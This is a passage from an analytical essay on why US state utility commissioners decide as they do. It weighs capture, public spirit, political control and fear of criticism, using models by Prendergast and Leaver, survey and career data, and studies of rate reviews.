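A profession can also be insular. When Congress set up the National Science Foundation, Senator Harvey Kilgore wanted the agency to consider geography and local economies when awarding research money. Vannevar Bush, an adviser on science policy, won support for panels of scientists instead. By 1989 twenty institutions received 40 per cent of federal research money, according to the essay in The American Prospect. The losers saw an old-boy network, though the winners said the panels rewarded quality. The losers could have been right even if every reviewer was honest, since reviewers may prefer work like their own.

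Good intentions can make mistakes worse. Caplan argues that voters who care about the whole country but hold biased beliefs about economics are more likely to cause severe political failures than selfish voters who understand the subject. Something similar could be true of regulators, since a commissioner who hopes for a job at the utility has a reason to keep it solvent.

### When a biased official is useful

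*The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast 2007) uses a mathematical model to show that bias can also help an agency. In some jobs the best official cares more about her clients than the public does, and in others she is more hostile to them.

In the 2004 draft, an official decides whether to grant a client something, and the right answer is equally likely to be yes or no. If she works hard she is right more often, but her employer cannot see how hard she works. Her satisfaction is:

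wage − cost of effort + v × client's benefit

Here v measures how much the official cares about the client, and it is negative if she is hostile. A sympathetic official will work harder only if the client gains from accurate decisions. A patient wants heart surgery only if he needs it, so he benefits from a careful doctor, and a doctor who cares about him will take more care. But people who have cheated on their taxes gain the most from a careless inspector. The public therefore does better with an inspector who has less sympathy for taxpayers.

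A utility that asks to recover an expense wants the money whether or not the expense is genuine. Suppose a commission's auditor checks 100 claims of $1 million each, half of them genuine and half false. A careless auditor judges 50% of each kind correctly, and a careful one 90%. Each approves 50 claims, so the company has no reason yet to prefer either. But the company can appeal. Suppose it wins back every genuine claim the auditor refused, while nobody notices the false claims she approved.

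| Auditor | Genuine claims approved | Genuine claims restored on appeal | False claims approved | Company receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 25 | 25 | 25 | $75m |
| Careful | 45 | 5 | 5 | $55m |

The company now gains $20 million from a careless audit, so an auditor who likes the company has a reason to check the files less carefully, and one who distrusts it has a reason to check them well. If a consumer advocate caught all the false claims as well, the company would receive $50 million with either auditor, and the commission would no longer benefit from having an auditor who distrusts the company.

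Prendergast assumes that the official reports what she finds. If a hostile auditor could hide evidence that supported the company, she might do more damage by hiding it than she prevented by working hard.

Choosing the right people is also difficult. If applicants disagree strongly enough about what the agency should do, those with extreme views take the jobs and moderates stay away, so the agency gets both the people it most wants and the people it least wants. The draft also finds that performance pay makes employees work harder but attracts people who care less about the job, so average motivation can fall.

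So even where the public spirit account is right about motives, an agency's decisions may still be bad for the public.

### Munger's reply

In a 1991 book, Leif Lewin collected evidence that voters, politicians and bureaucrats often act for the public good. Michael Munger, a political scientist at Duke University, wrote a reply. He does not dispute that many officials are public-spirited, and he calls the evidence on voters and politicians "perfectly valid and important". But he denies that it refutes public choice theory, and his argument would apply equally to Kelman.

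Munger sees the theory as a way to work out what would happen if people were self-interested, so that the designers of institutions can guard against it. He imagines visitors from the future suggesting that James Madison drop the separation of powers because officials often act in the public interest. Madison replies that this doesn't solve the problem, since only angels would always act that way. State rules against private conversations about pending cases follow similar logic, because they bind honest and dishonest commissioners alike.

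Brennan and Buchanan had taken much the same position in 1988. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), they say their cynical model is morally defensible if the purpose is to improve the rules of politics.

Munger adds that motives often matter less than information. A voter who cares only about the public still has little reason to study rates of return, so she cannot punish a commissioner who sets one too high. Even without cynicism, officials who believe in their service will ask for more money to provide it, and legislators from farm districts, who oversee the farm agencies, will want to give it to them. *Explaining Self-Interested Behavior of Public-Spirited Policy Makers* says that public choice has predicted government decisions fairly well, even though officials do not simply pursue their own advantage. It attributes this record to psychological processes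 that affect well-intentioned people too.

Munger's reply works as advice on design, although the precautions have a drawback if they drive away the people who came for the mission. It works less well as a defence of the theory's predictions, because planning for a worst case doesn't mean expecting it. An engineer can design a bridge for a once-in-a-century flood without predicting one this year. But Munger also says that politics is all too predictable "because people can be counted upon to act in their self-interest". That is a claim about how people actually behave, and Lewin's evidence counts against it.

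Munger also stretches the meaning of self-interest. He counts a legislator as self-interested when she follows her own ideology against her voters' wishes, because she is doing what she wants. By that definition, Kahn was self-interested when he opened the airlines to competition, and so is every commissioner who follows her conscience.

Munger's budget figures are also inconclusive. US federal spending per person, in 2010 dollars, rose from $5,500 in 1970 to $12,300 in 2010. He calls this an increase of 224 per cent, but it is 124 per cent. He concedes that voters may have wanted the increase. Spending per person was $8,300 in both 1990 and 2000, and a constant desire for bigger budgets cannot by itself explain why growth stopped for a decade and then resumed.

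His better argument is that "it takes a model to beat a model". Critics have shown that people are not always selfish, but have not produced a rival theory that predicts how institutions will behave. He admits that some of public choice theory's predictions have failed. Ginsburg reviewed the tests and found no support for the most pessimistic ones. For example, a strictly rational citizen would never vote, because one vote almost never decides an election, yet millions do. Some theorists answered that people vote because they enjoy it, which explains nothing. Others revised the theory, making it more accurate and less gloomy about democracy. *Public Administration, Public Choice and the Pathos of Reform* (1979) took nearly the opposite view from Munger's, that public choice might help to explain government agencies but would consistently lose the argument over how to reform them.

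Public choice can still yield predictions if its supporters say in advance which group can reward or punish an official, and how. They must then accept that a decision against that group counts as evidence against the theory, even if the official enjoyed making it.

### Political control as a third driver

Kahn's appointment points to another reason a regulator might change course, which is political control. Elected officials fund an agency, appoint its leaders and can sometimes dismiss them, and they may use these powers to direct its decisions. A commissioner may approve a power station because the governor wants it built, even if no utility has offered her anything and she has no strong view on power stations.

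Economists describe such a commissioner as an agent, someone who acts for another person, the principal. *Are Bureaucrats Free of Cognitive Bias?*, published by Law & Liberty, describes a model in which a regulator takes account of the rewards she will get from a political overseer who cares about short-run results. An essay in The American Prospect quotes a 1984 article by the political scientist Terry Moe, who saw all of politics as a chain of such relationships, from citizens through politicians to the most junior official. The essay objects that this view leaves out values such as justice.

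Stigler treated politicians mainly as go-betweens for producers and consumers. If he was right, political control is only a way for organised groups to influence the agency. But a governor may also have aims of her own, such as lowering bills before an election or promoting nuclear power because she believes in it. A researcher who ignores her could mistake the effect of her orders for the industry's influence or the commissioners' own convictions.

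Elections make the three accounts hard to separate, because a new governor often brings new donors and appoints new commissioners. But if an industry gains a new way to donate while the same people hold every office, a quick change in decisions would favour the public choice account. If the same staff reverse themselves after a new president takes office but before any new appointees arrive, political control is the likelier cause.

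The public spirit account is the easiest of the three to adjust after the fact, because one can always claim that officials believed in whatever they did. To test it, a researcher has to measure their beliefs separately, preferably before the decision. Testing is harder after an accident, because officials may tighten the rules for fear of criticism, a motive that economists study with models of reputation and that could be mistaken for the motive in any of the three accounts.

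The table shows what each account predicts if it alone explains how regulators act. For a state commission, the equivalent of a new president is a new governor.

| Event | Public choice: decisions follow organised groups | Public spirit: decisions follow the beliefs of commissioners and staff | Political control: decisions follow elected officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input costs fall | The company keeps part of the saving; customers get more where they are better organised | Prices fall as far as officials think right, so agencies with different beliefs act differently under the same pressure | Prices fall sooner and further where the governor or legislature wants lower bills |
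| The industry gains a new way to donate | Decisions move towards the industry | No change while the same people decide | No change unless donations alter who wins office or what the winners want |
| A rival group gets public funding | Decisions move towards that group | Change only where the group supplies facts or arguments that persuade officials | No change from the funding itself; a shift if elected officials now favour the group |
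| Officials' terms lengthen | Groups that work through elections or reappointment lose influence; future employers keep theirs | Little change at first; secure jobs may later attract more people with a sense of mission | Decisions respond more slowly to elections |
| An accident makes the news | Rules tighten while the public pays attention, then loosen as the industry regains its advantage | Rules tighten if officials learn something new about the danger, and stay tight after the coverage ends | Rules tighten if elected officials demand it |
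| A new president takes office | Little change if the same groups keep the same power to reward and punish | Change comes only as people with different beliefs join the agency | Decisions change soon, even among staff who were there before |

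## Whose priorities commissioners share: the twelve-state survey

Testing the public spirit account requires evidence of commissioners' beliefs that doesn't come from their decisions, such as their answers to a survey. In *Potential Responsiveness in the Bureaucracy*, Gormley, Hoadley and Williams (1983) compared the priorities of utility commissioners in twelve states with those of commission staff, utility executives, governmental consumer advocates and citizen activists. The research in those states covered 284 people, according to Gormley's *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation* (1983).

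The three political scientists measured "attitudinal concurrence", or how closely two groups' priorities match, for two kinds of priority. Issue priorities concern which problems a commission should take up, such as rising fuel costs or households that cannot pay. Value priorities concern which aims matter most in handling them, such as whether low bills should come before reliable supply.

An invented example shows the idea. Four people rank the same four aims, with 1 as the most important:

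| Aim | Commissioner | Staff member | Utility executive | Consumer advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable supply | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fair division of costs among customers | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A financially sound utility | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Low bills | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Total distance from the commissioner | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The last row adds up the differences in rank. This commissioner's ranking is as close to the executive's as to her own staff's, and much further from the advocate's.

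Gormley and colleagues found that, broadly, on both issues and values, commissioners agreed more with staff and utility executives than with governmental consumer advocates. The result is discouraging for anyone who hoped that a publicly funded advocate would persuade commissioners to see things as households do, although whether advocates change prices is a separate question.

Commissioners agreed with citizen activists fairly well about which issues mattered but much less about values. For example, an activist and a commissioner might both rank winter heating bills first, but the activist might want a discount for poor households while the commissioner wants every customer to pay what the service costs. Gormley and colleagues concluded that citizens who get an issue onto the agenda may still lose when the commission settles the policy, and that responsiveness on the agenda may be little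 more than "an exercise in symbolic politics". That reading is harsh, because a commissioner can take the activists' complaint seriously, study it and still come to a different view.

### How commissioners and executives could come to agree

Public choice theory suggests that commissioners will side with executives over advocates, who have much less to offer them. It less easily explains why commissioners would follow their staff, who have no campaign money and few jobs to give. *Political economy of the utility rate-making process*, a public choice study from George Mason University, fits staff into the theory by treating them as an interest group that competes with commissioners, utilities and customers for the money at stake in a rate case. But the study assumes that a staff's influence depends on its size, so it cannot show that this is why commissioners follow their staff.

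The public spirit account more easily explains commissioners' closeness to staff. Gormley, quoted in Zearfoss's *The Structure of State Utility Commissions and Protection of the Captive Ratepayer* (1998), describes staff who explain economics and accounting to the commissioners, analyse the utility's proposals, interpret the other parties' positions and write the commission's opinions. Commissioners do not have time to read every transcript and often choose among the options staff give them. Over the years, they could easily adopt the staff's priorities too.

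Commissioners could also have chosen staff who already shared their priorities. Gormley considered this the more important reason for the agreement, because commissioners often appoint senior staff themselves instead of taking them from the civil service. In that case the commissioners have shaped the staff, and the survey would show the same agreement.

Executives and staff may also have similar priorities because they had the same professional training. An accountant at the commission and an accountant at the utility, for example, studied the same depreciation rules. A commissioner who adopts her staff's professional outlook will then agree with the executives too, even if no one at the utility has tried to influence her. Researchers would have to compare engineers with engineers and lawyers with lawyers to separate the effects of training from those of pressure.

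Part of the gap between commissioners and advocates comes from their jobs. The state pays the advocate to argue for one side, while the commissioner must also keep the company able to borrow. This can't explain the whole result, because the executive also argues for one side, yet Gormley and colleagues found that commissioners were closer to the executives than to the advocates. Perhaps the executives gave more agreeable answers. An executive who cares mostly about profit has good reason to tell an interviewer that he cares about reliable supply, while an advocate who wants lower bills has no reason to hide it.

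So the survey is weak evidence of capture. It shows that commissioners and executives wanted similar things, or said they did, but capture requires that the industry's own efforts caused this. Interviews with the same commissioners before they took office and again some years later would be more informative. If their views had moved towards the executives', that would suggest that contact or incentives had changed them, whereas unchanged views would suggest that the agreement came from how the commissioners were chosen. Sharing the executives' aims also does not determine how a commissioner will decide a case. The commissioner in the table puts reliable supply first, as the executive does, but may still think that a 7 per cent return is enough to pay for it.

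Agreement is also different from trust. Douglas Jones, an economist who used to direct the commissions' research institute, surveyed former commissioners about how far they trusted other participants in regulation. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Utility Commissioners and Who They Trust* lists colleagues, staff, commissioners in other states and the utilities among the relationships he covered. A commissioner can reject a utility's aims but still rely on its cost figures, which is all that information capture requires. Gormley thought that if industries dominate regulation, they do it "through the control of information, not personnel".

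### Which customers get heard on which issues

In his own 1983 article, Gormley argued that the balance of power in a commission changes with the issue. He distinguished issues by their technical complexity and by how much they set consumers against each other. He expected citizen groups, which he called grass-roots advocates, to do well when an issue is simple enough to argue without experts. State officials who speak for consumers, whom he called proxy advocates, can afford experts. But he expected them to do well only when consumers mostly want the same thing, because an attorney general who represents every household cannot easily side with some against others.

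Ordinary commission decisions include every combination of technical complexity and disagreement among consumers. The rate of return is complicated, but every customer would like it to be lower, so a consumer advocate can contest it but a citizen group will struggle to. A discount for poor households is easy to understand, but other customers have to pay for it, so the issue suits a citizen group better than an official advocate. Both may do well on a rule that bills must be readable. Neither has an advantage on how to divide the cost of a power station between daytime and night-time users, which is technical and divides consumers. On that question, commissioners will hear mainly from their own staff, the utility and any factory that can pay for a consultant.

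Gormley tested the theory on four issue areas with data from 51 commissions, using regression and a related method for yes-or-no outcomes. The results fitted his expectations, and case studies from the twelve states were consistent with them. He concluded that scholars should stop assuming that every regulatory issue is complex and divisive.

This complicates the survey result and makes it harder to speak of "the consumer" at all. If commissioners stand far from consumer advocates on average, that average combines issues on which advocates can win with issues on which they hardly have a case. Gormley's *The Politics of Public Utility Regulation*, which draws on interviews with all five groups, describes conflicts between consumer groups and environmentalists and between poor customers and consumers as a whole, among others.

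A similar dispute arose in California forty years later, when the state's commission voted to reduce payments to households with rooftop solar panels, as Southern California Edison and other utilities wanted. Critics attacked the commissioners, but consumer advocates had also asked for a reduction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The revolving door at public utilities commissions* (2023). Someone who looked only at whether the commissioners agreed with the utilities would have mistaken this vote for a defeat for consumers.

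Zearfoss identifies complexity and public scrutiny as the two features of an issue that most affect who has influence over it. A utility's lawyers and experts have the most influence when an issue is hard to follow and the public isn't watching. Public choice theory predicts much the same.

### Can a commission afford to disagree?

A commissioner may want to refuse a utility's request but be unable to justify the refusal. In "An Alternative to the Capture Theory" (1984), the political scientist William Berry argued that a theory of regulation should account for what regulators want without assuming that they get it. They may lack the information, the analysts or the money. A commission with four accountants may approve a doubtful expense because nobody had time to check it, and to outsiders the approval looks the same as a favour to the utility.

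Berry had already tried to measure the difference in a 1979 article, which Zearfoss summarises. He rated how professional each commission was on two indices. One covered operating resources, namely staff size, staff pay and the use of computers. The other covered recruitment, including how the state chose commissioners, how long they served, and whether staff had on-the-job training and job protection. More professional commissions were more likely to design rates that favoured captive customers, who have no other supplier, and particularly the very poor.

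Gormley also found that members of the public took part in energy rate cases more often in states with less professional commissions. He thought citizens' groups stepped in where they could not count on the commission to match the utility's experts. He argued that the mix of professions matters more than the number of professionals, because economists, engineers and lawyers notice different things, and hiring more engineers could leave a commission still missing what engineers tend to miss.

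Zearfoss later examined 38 decisions, made between 1987 and 1994 in 34 states and the District of Columbia, that gave local telephone companies more freedom to set prices and keep profits. Companies had begun asking for this freedom in the late 1980s on the ground that competition was coming, but most households still had only one company to choose from. Commissions could attach safeguards such as a freeze or cap on basic rates, penalties for poor service, and a date for reviewing or ending the arrangement. Commissions with more resources and more professional staff imposed stricter safeguards, after Zearfoss accounted for political and demographic conditions.

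These findings count against the crudest version of capture, in which companies have bought a commission's loyalty, because such a commission would have little use for better analysts. They fit information capture quite well. If companies win partly because the commission cannot check their claims, hiring people who can check them should help customers.

However, thirty-eight decisions are few for a model with so many factors. Legislatures also decide how much a commission can spend, and Zearfoss cites Robert Cushman, who suggested in 1941 that some legislatures kept commissions small because they did not want aggressive enforcement. A legislature that wants customers protected may pay for a large staff and also press the commission to be strict, in which case political control explains both the staff size and the strictness. Organised groups may affect the budget too, since the George Mason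 study found that customers, utilities and the commission itself all had some influence on it. Zearfoss's publisher, a research institute that the commissions funded, also had an interest in the conclusion that commissions need more money.

### Where commissioners come from and where they go

Commissioners' earlier careers could explain some of their agreement with staff and executives. The Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit, surveyed the backgrounds of nearly 200 commissioners serving in 2004. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Utility Regulators Have Political Ties* reports that 42 per cent were former state legislators or had worked for legislators or governors. Only seven commissioners in the country had extensive experience as consumer watchdogs. Of the commissioners surveyed, 22 per cent had investments in energy or communications businesses, or had a spouse who did.

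James Kerr, a North Carolina commissioner, replied that "nobody does this job that doesn't want to do the best they can". He also said his eight-year term and $107,000 salary gave him the independence to stand up for consumers. His first remark sums up the public spirit account, though the term and salary are the kind of precautions a public choice theorist would recommend.

Heern (2023), in *Who's controlling our energy future*, assembled a much larger record. He identified 818 commissioners who served between 2000 and 2020 and found the earlier careers of 805. Many had more than one kind of experience:

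| Earlier experience | All | Appointed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility regulation | 42% | 45% | 26% |
| Elected office | 33% | 26% | 65% |
| Governor's staff, appointees or personal circle | 30% | 34% | 12% |
| Utility or fossil fuel industry | 25% | 28% | 14% |

Another 19 per cent of all commissioners had worked or studied in the environmental field. Over the two decades, the share with industry experience rose from 15 to 28 per cent and the share with environmental experience from 12 to 29 per cent. If experience shapes priorities, today's commissioners may agree more with executives on some questions, and more with environmentalists on others, than the commissioners Gormley and colleagues interviewed did.

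From the early 1990s until 2009, three-quarters of Florida's utility commissioners had experience in utility regulation, and most of those had come from the commission's own staff. After reports of improper ties between utilities, commissioners and staff, Governor Charlie Crist forced several commissioners out and appointed a newspaper editor and a county accountant. Commissioners appointed since then have had fewer ties to the utilities but have known less about the work, and the share with regulatory experience has fallen to 40 per cent.

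Governors evidently can change who sits on a commission, but their party predicts little about the backgrounds of the people they choose. Heern found that a Democratic governor raised the share of commissioners from environmental advocacy or green business by only 1.7 percentage points, and the effect disappeared in a stricter test. He found no effect on the share from industry.

Heern traced the later careers of 473 of the 818 commissioners. Half of those 473 went on to work in or close to the industries they had regulated, and many became consultants. Many of the other 345 had probably retired. The share for all 818 is between 29 per cent, if none of the untraced commissioners took such jobs, and 71 per cent, if all of them did.

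The job a commissioner takes after leaving office can reflect long-held beliefs as well as a reward for past votes. In an earlier study of votes on environmental questions by 23 Montana commissioners, Heern found that the second most anti-environmental voter had come from the oil and gas industry and later returned to it. The most pro-environmental voter had sponsored green laws as a state legislator and joined an environmental group after leaving the commission. Either commissioner could have voted with a future employer in mind or simply held the same beliefs throughout.

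## Rate reviews when costs fall: bribery, conviction or fear of criticism

When a utility's costs fall, the company keeps the saving until the commission resets its prices. Suppose the invented utility with 250,000 households, which collects $340 million a year, cuts its annual operating costs by $10 million. Since allowed revenue is costs plus a return on capital, a new rate case would lower its revenue to $330 million. The company has no reason to start one, so each household keeps paying $40 a year too much.

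The commission can open a case itself. A review takes months of staff time, so a small saving may not justify one, but a saving of $10 million a year surely would. If the commissioners do nothing, the company may have bribed them, or they may sincerely think it needs the money. They may also suspect that costs have fallen but not be sure, and not want to make a mistake in public.

Two economists argued in the early 1970s that commissions mostly try to stay out of trouble. In *The Basic Behavior of Regulatory Commissions*, Hilton (1972) reasoned that because commissioners' terms rarely line up with the governor's, a commissioner does not expect reappointment and keeps the companies content in the hope that one of them will hire her. Hilton called this "minimal squawk" behaviour.

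Joskow (1974), in *Inflation and Environmental Concern*, thought that commissions wanted to minimise conflict. In the standard economic model of the time, the regulator constantly checked the company's return on capital and adjusted prices to keep that return fair. According to the summary of Joskow's view in *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, commissioners cared more about the price of electricity than about the company's return, and they left the company alone as long as the price did not rise. Joskow found that utilities asked for more hearings when the average cost of producing electricity rose, and he expected "virtually no" reviews when it fell.

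Costs soon rose, and after 1973, according to Joskow (1989), utilities asked for much larger rate increases, politicians and commissions resisted, and the companies' finances worsened sharply. *Regulatory capture and the Rhode Island Public Utilities Commission* (1995) describes the commissioners of the 1970s as "allocating misery among rival and intensely vocal groups". It argues that capture theorists had observed commissions only in the part of a cycle when commissions were looking after the companies' finances.

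Falling costs are a better test of a commission's motives than rising ones. Commissioners have to respond when rising costs lead a utility to file a request, but nothing happens after costs fall unless they decide to act.

### A regulator with a reputation to protect

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled conflict avoidance mathematically. Minimal squawk behaviour means making decisions so as to avoid public criticism from the parties best placed to expose a mistake. Leaver's commissioner wants to make good decisions and wants people to think that she makes them but, unlike Hilton's, need not want a job at the utility. Leaver quotes a manager in the British health service who, after nearly twenty years, had no intention of "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on".

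The model has three players: a commissioner, a company and an outside evaluator. The company's unavoidable costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the company knows which. The commissioner can be tough and open a review to cut prices, or be generous and do nothing. A review is the right decision if costs are low, but it wastes everyone's time and money if they are high.

Before deciding, the commissioner makes her own estimate of the company's costs. Leaver calls this estimate a signal. Able commissioners get accurate signals more often than weak commissioners do. Each commissioner knows which type she is, but the company and the evaluator do not.

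The evaluator stands for her professional peers or her future employers. He forms a belief, between 0 and 1, about how likely it is that she is able. Her total satisfaction is:

W (if her decision is right) + δ × the evaluator's belief that she is able

W is the pleasure of having done a good job, and δ is the weight she puts on her reputation.

The company moves first by making known when it will complain. It prefers a generous commissioner, so its best policy is to publicise her harsh mistakes and keep quiet about everything else. If she opens a review and costs turn out to be high, the company issues critical press releases. If she wrongly leaves prices alone, it keeps the $10 million and says nothing.

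If the regulator opens a review and the company doesn't complain, the evaluator can infer that she was right. Leaver adds that the cost figures come out in the hearing anyway. If she does nothing, no figures come out and the company doesn't want to reveal them, so the evaluator never finds out whether she missed a saving.

To see what this does to her, suppose that able commissioners read costs correctly 90 per cent of the time and weak ones 60 per cent, and that half of all commissioners are able. Assume at first that every commissioner follows her signal. Now take 100 able and 100 weak commissioners who have received a low-cost signal and opened a review:

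| Result of the review | Able commissioners | Weak commissioners | Evaluator's belief that she is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: costs were low | 90 | 60 | 90 ÷ 150 = 0.6 |
| Wrong: costs were high | 10 | 40 | 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 |

Able and weak commissioners do nothing equally often, so after a generous decision the evaluator's belief stays at 0.5.

A weak commissioner who has a low-cost signal can work out what a review will do to her reputation. It has a 60 per cent chance of raising the evaluator's belief to 0.6 and a 40 per cent chance of lowering it to 0.2:

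0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44

A commissioner who does nothing keeps 0.5. For an able commissioner, the same review is worth 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, so she welcomes the chance to show her ability.

The weak commissioner still believes that the review is probably justified. It has a 60 per cent chance of being the right decision, against 40 per cent for doing nothing, so conviction gives her a reason worth 0.2W to go ahead. Concern for her reputation gives her a reason worth 0.06δ to hold back. If δ is more than about 3.3 times W, fear of criticism outweighs her conviction. She then leaves the price too high, although she is sincere, nobody has offered her anything and the company has not had to complain.

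A weak commissioner can't avoid opening reviews every time. If weak commissioners never opened them, the evaluator would take any review as proof of ability, and a weak commissioner could gain a perfect reputation by opening one. Leaver shows that weak commissioners instead sometimes open a review when they get a signal that costs are low, and sometimes ignore the signal.

The bias is small with these abilities. Solving Leaver's equations for the example shows that a weak commissioner who cared only about her reputation would still open about 87 per cent of the reviews her signals called for. Half of the commissioners are able and open all of theirs, so 6 or 7 of every 100 reviews called for would not be opened. That number rises to 25 if able commissioners never err and weak ones only guess.

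The bias depends on the company being the only informed critic. If a consumer group could expose the commissioner's generous mistakes as reliably as the company exposes her harsh ones, a weak commissioner who ignored a low-cost signal would be right only 40 per cent of the time. Her expected reputation would be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36, so she would do better to open the review, which would give her 0.44. Leaver expects minimal squawk behaviour to diminish as more informed groups take part, though she notes that consumers find it hard to organise.

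Minimal squawk behaviour only partly fits each account of regulation. The decision favours the party that can punish the commissioner, as public choice theory predicts. But she is not cynical, and she would follow her signal if her reputation did not depend on the result. Stigler's advice to change what commissioners gain from serving the industry would not help much here, because all she gains is that the industry does not criticise her.

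### Why the length of a term matters

To test the model, Leaver needed something that changes how much commissioners worry about their reputations. She chose the length of their terms, which state law fixes. In her model, a commissioner enjoys having made a good decision for as long as she stays in office, and she depends on her reputation after she leaves. A longer term gives her more years of satisfaction and postpones the day when she needs the evaluator's good opinion. For a term of T years and an interest rate i, the weight on reputation is:

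δ = 1 / ((1 + i)^(T+1) − 1)

The next table applies this to the weak commissioner with a low-cost signal, at an interest rate of 5 per cent and with W set to 1.

| Term | Weight on reputation (δ) | Expected loss of reputation from a review (0.06 × δ) | Gain in satisfaction from a review (0.2 × W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 3.6 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 years | 2.9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 6 years | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

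A regulator with a four-year term sometimes ignores her signal, but she always follows it if her term is five or six years. If regulators fear criticism, longer terms should therefore bring more reviews when costs fall.

Leaver built a second model for bribery. Its commissioners don't care about their reputations and are all equally accurate, but they differ in how much they care about making good decisions. The company offers to pay commissioners to do nothing when its costs are low, and those who care least about good decisions accept. Following the economist Jean Tirole, she assumes that longer terms make bribery easier because the two sides have time to build trust and each can blackmail the other over past deals. This capture hypothesis predicts that longer terms lead to fewer reviews when costs fall.

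Commissioners motivated only by conviction would follow their signals regardless of term length. When costs are high, term length would make no difference under any of the three motives, because doing nothing is then both the right decision and the one the company wants.

### Reviews and prices in 39 states

Leaver collected the terms of office and the dates of rate reviews from NARUC's yearbooks. She matched them with the accounts of 99 private electric companies that each served households in only one state. The main data cover 39 states from 1982 to 1990. She used the change in a company's operating expenses in the year before as a stand-in for the commissioner's signal.

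Five of the states changed their terms in those years, and their average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. Pennsylvania made the biggest cut, from ten years to five in 1986. Another 24 states kept long terms, nearly all of six years. The share of companies facing a new review fell from 64 per cent in 1982 to 5 per cent in 1990 in the states that changed, and from 57 to 25 per cent in those that kept long terms. The share fell by 26 percentage points more where terms had become shorter, although the difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level.

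She also found eleven states that had cut their terms since the 1970s, and lined up their records by the year of the cut. The share of companies under review dropped by about 20 percentage points that year, with no clear trend before or after. Reviews were becoming rarer everywhere during the 1980s, however, and the before-and-after comparison picks up some of that decline, which weakens the evidence.

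Leaver then used regression to account for other differences among companies, commissions and states, and for the possibility that one review makes another less likely the following year. Extending a term from five to six years raised the chance of a review by 6.3 percentage points on average. The effect was 12.4 points for companies with the most favourable change in costs, and it disappeared for those with the steepest cost increases. This is the pattern expected if regulators fear criticism, and the opposite of the one expected under the capture hypothesis.

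The result held up in most of her other versions of the analysis. In one, she compared each company with itself over time and used figures from earlier years to guard against something else driving both the terms and the reviews. Longer terms again went with more reviews after costs had fallen and made no difference otherwise. In the simplest comparisons of each company with itself, the estimate of the extra effect in years of falling costs was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

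Household prices also fell with longer terms, by 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour for each additional year. Leaver translates this into about $20 a year for an average household, assuming that it used 105 million BTU of electricity a year, or about 30,800 kilowatt-hours. That seems far too much, and the figure may cover all the fuels a household burned. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would have saved $6.66.

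### What else could explain the result

NARUC's yearbooks do not consistently record who asked for a review, so Leaver had to count all reviews, although her theory is about those that commissions open. Utilities probably requested most of these reviews. *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs* (Fremeth and Holburn, 2010) reports that rate reviews for a larger set of private electric companies led to 504 price increases and only 90 cuts between 1982 and 1990.

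Leaver answers with evidence on prices. If longer terms had only encouraged utilities to ask for more money, households should have paid more, but they paid less. This is a fair reply, though it doesn't show how longer terms lowered prices. Commissioners might, for example, have granted smaller increases without opening any extra reviews.

Leaver also rejects only one version of capture, which assumes that long terms make collusion easier. Hilton's commissioner is lenient toward the utility because she will soon need a job, so she should be more lenient when her term is short, just like the commissioner who fears criticism. Leaver sets this possibility aside because, she argues, laws have largely closed the revolving door. Yet Heern found many former commissioners working in or close to the industries they had regulated.

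The two motives differ little in any case. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bureaucratic minimal squawk behaviour*, regulators want to signal their worth to the job market. Longer terms could also produce more reviews by weakening groups that influence commissioners through reappointment. So the results are evidence against long-running collusion, but they do not rule out self-interest, and Leaver does not claim that they do. She accepts that companies might be able to bribe commissioners but find threats more effective.

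The effect may also be too large for the model to explain. In the worked example, fear of criticism prevents at most 6 or 7 of every 100 reviews that the signals call for, even if commissioners care about nothing else. Leaver estimates a rise of 12 percentage points from a single extra year for companies with the most favourable change in costs. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since hers includes reviews that utilities requested. But something besides fear probably contributed, unless able and weak commissioners differ much more than in the example.

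Learning is the most likely alternative explanation. A commissioner with a longer term usually has more experience, and she may open more reviews because she has become better at spotting savings. Leaver gives two reasons to think that learning does not explain the whole effect. First, she used the number of companies a commission had reviewed in the previous year as a rough measure of its experience. When she controlled for this, longer terms had a smaller effect on average but a stronger one when costs were falling. Second, reviews dropped suddenly after a state shortened its commissioners' terms. Sitting commissioners kept their experience when the law changed, so if only learning mattered, reviews should have declined gradually.

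The sudden drop is the better of these arguments, but it comes from the comparison that the general decline of the 1980s affects most. The abstract of the version Leaver published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009 still describes the data as rejecting capture and, with suitable caution, as "consistent with" minimal squawk behaviour.

### Experience, staff and rulings in other states

Fremeth and Holburn's explanation, like Berry's, doesn't require commissioners to be corrupt or afraid. A commission must base its decisions on evidence, or a court may overturn them. A utility that wants higher prices supplies the evidence itself, but when a commission wants lower prices, its staff have to find the evidence, most of which is in the utility's books. A commission that knows little about the utility will therefore open few reviews and struggle to refuse the utility's own requests.

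Their example is Duke Energy in North Carolina. A business analyst in its accounting department alleged that the company had under-reported its regulated income by $124 million between 1998 and 2000, which would have hidden profits above the permitted level. The state commission did not notice for almost three years, until the analyst came forward.

To test the explanation, Fremeth and Holburn studied price changes at 190 private electric companies in 48 states from 1980 to 2000. In a typical year, a company had about a 24 per cent chance of an increase and a 5 per cent chance of a cut. They estimated how these chances changed with several sources of information, while allowing for interest rates, fuel costs, new plant and lasting differences between states and companies:

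| Change in the commission's information | Chance of an increase (percentage points) | Chance of a cut (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners' average time in office rises from 3.9 to 6.7 years | −2.3 | +1.9 |
| Commission staff rise from 39 to 83 per million residents | No clear effect | +1.2 |
| Other states have granted the company's affiliates $82 million more in increases over three years | +3.1 | No clear effect |
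| Other states have ordered $33 million more in cuts for its affiliates over three years | No clear effect | +1.2 |
| The nuclear safety regulator has recently fined the company | −5.1 | No clear effect |

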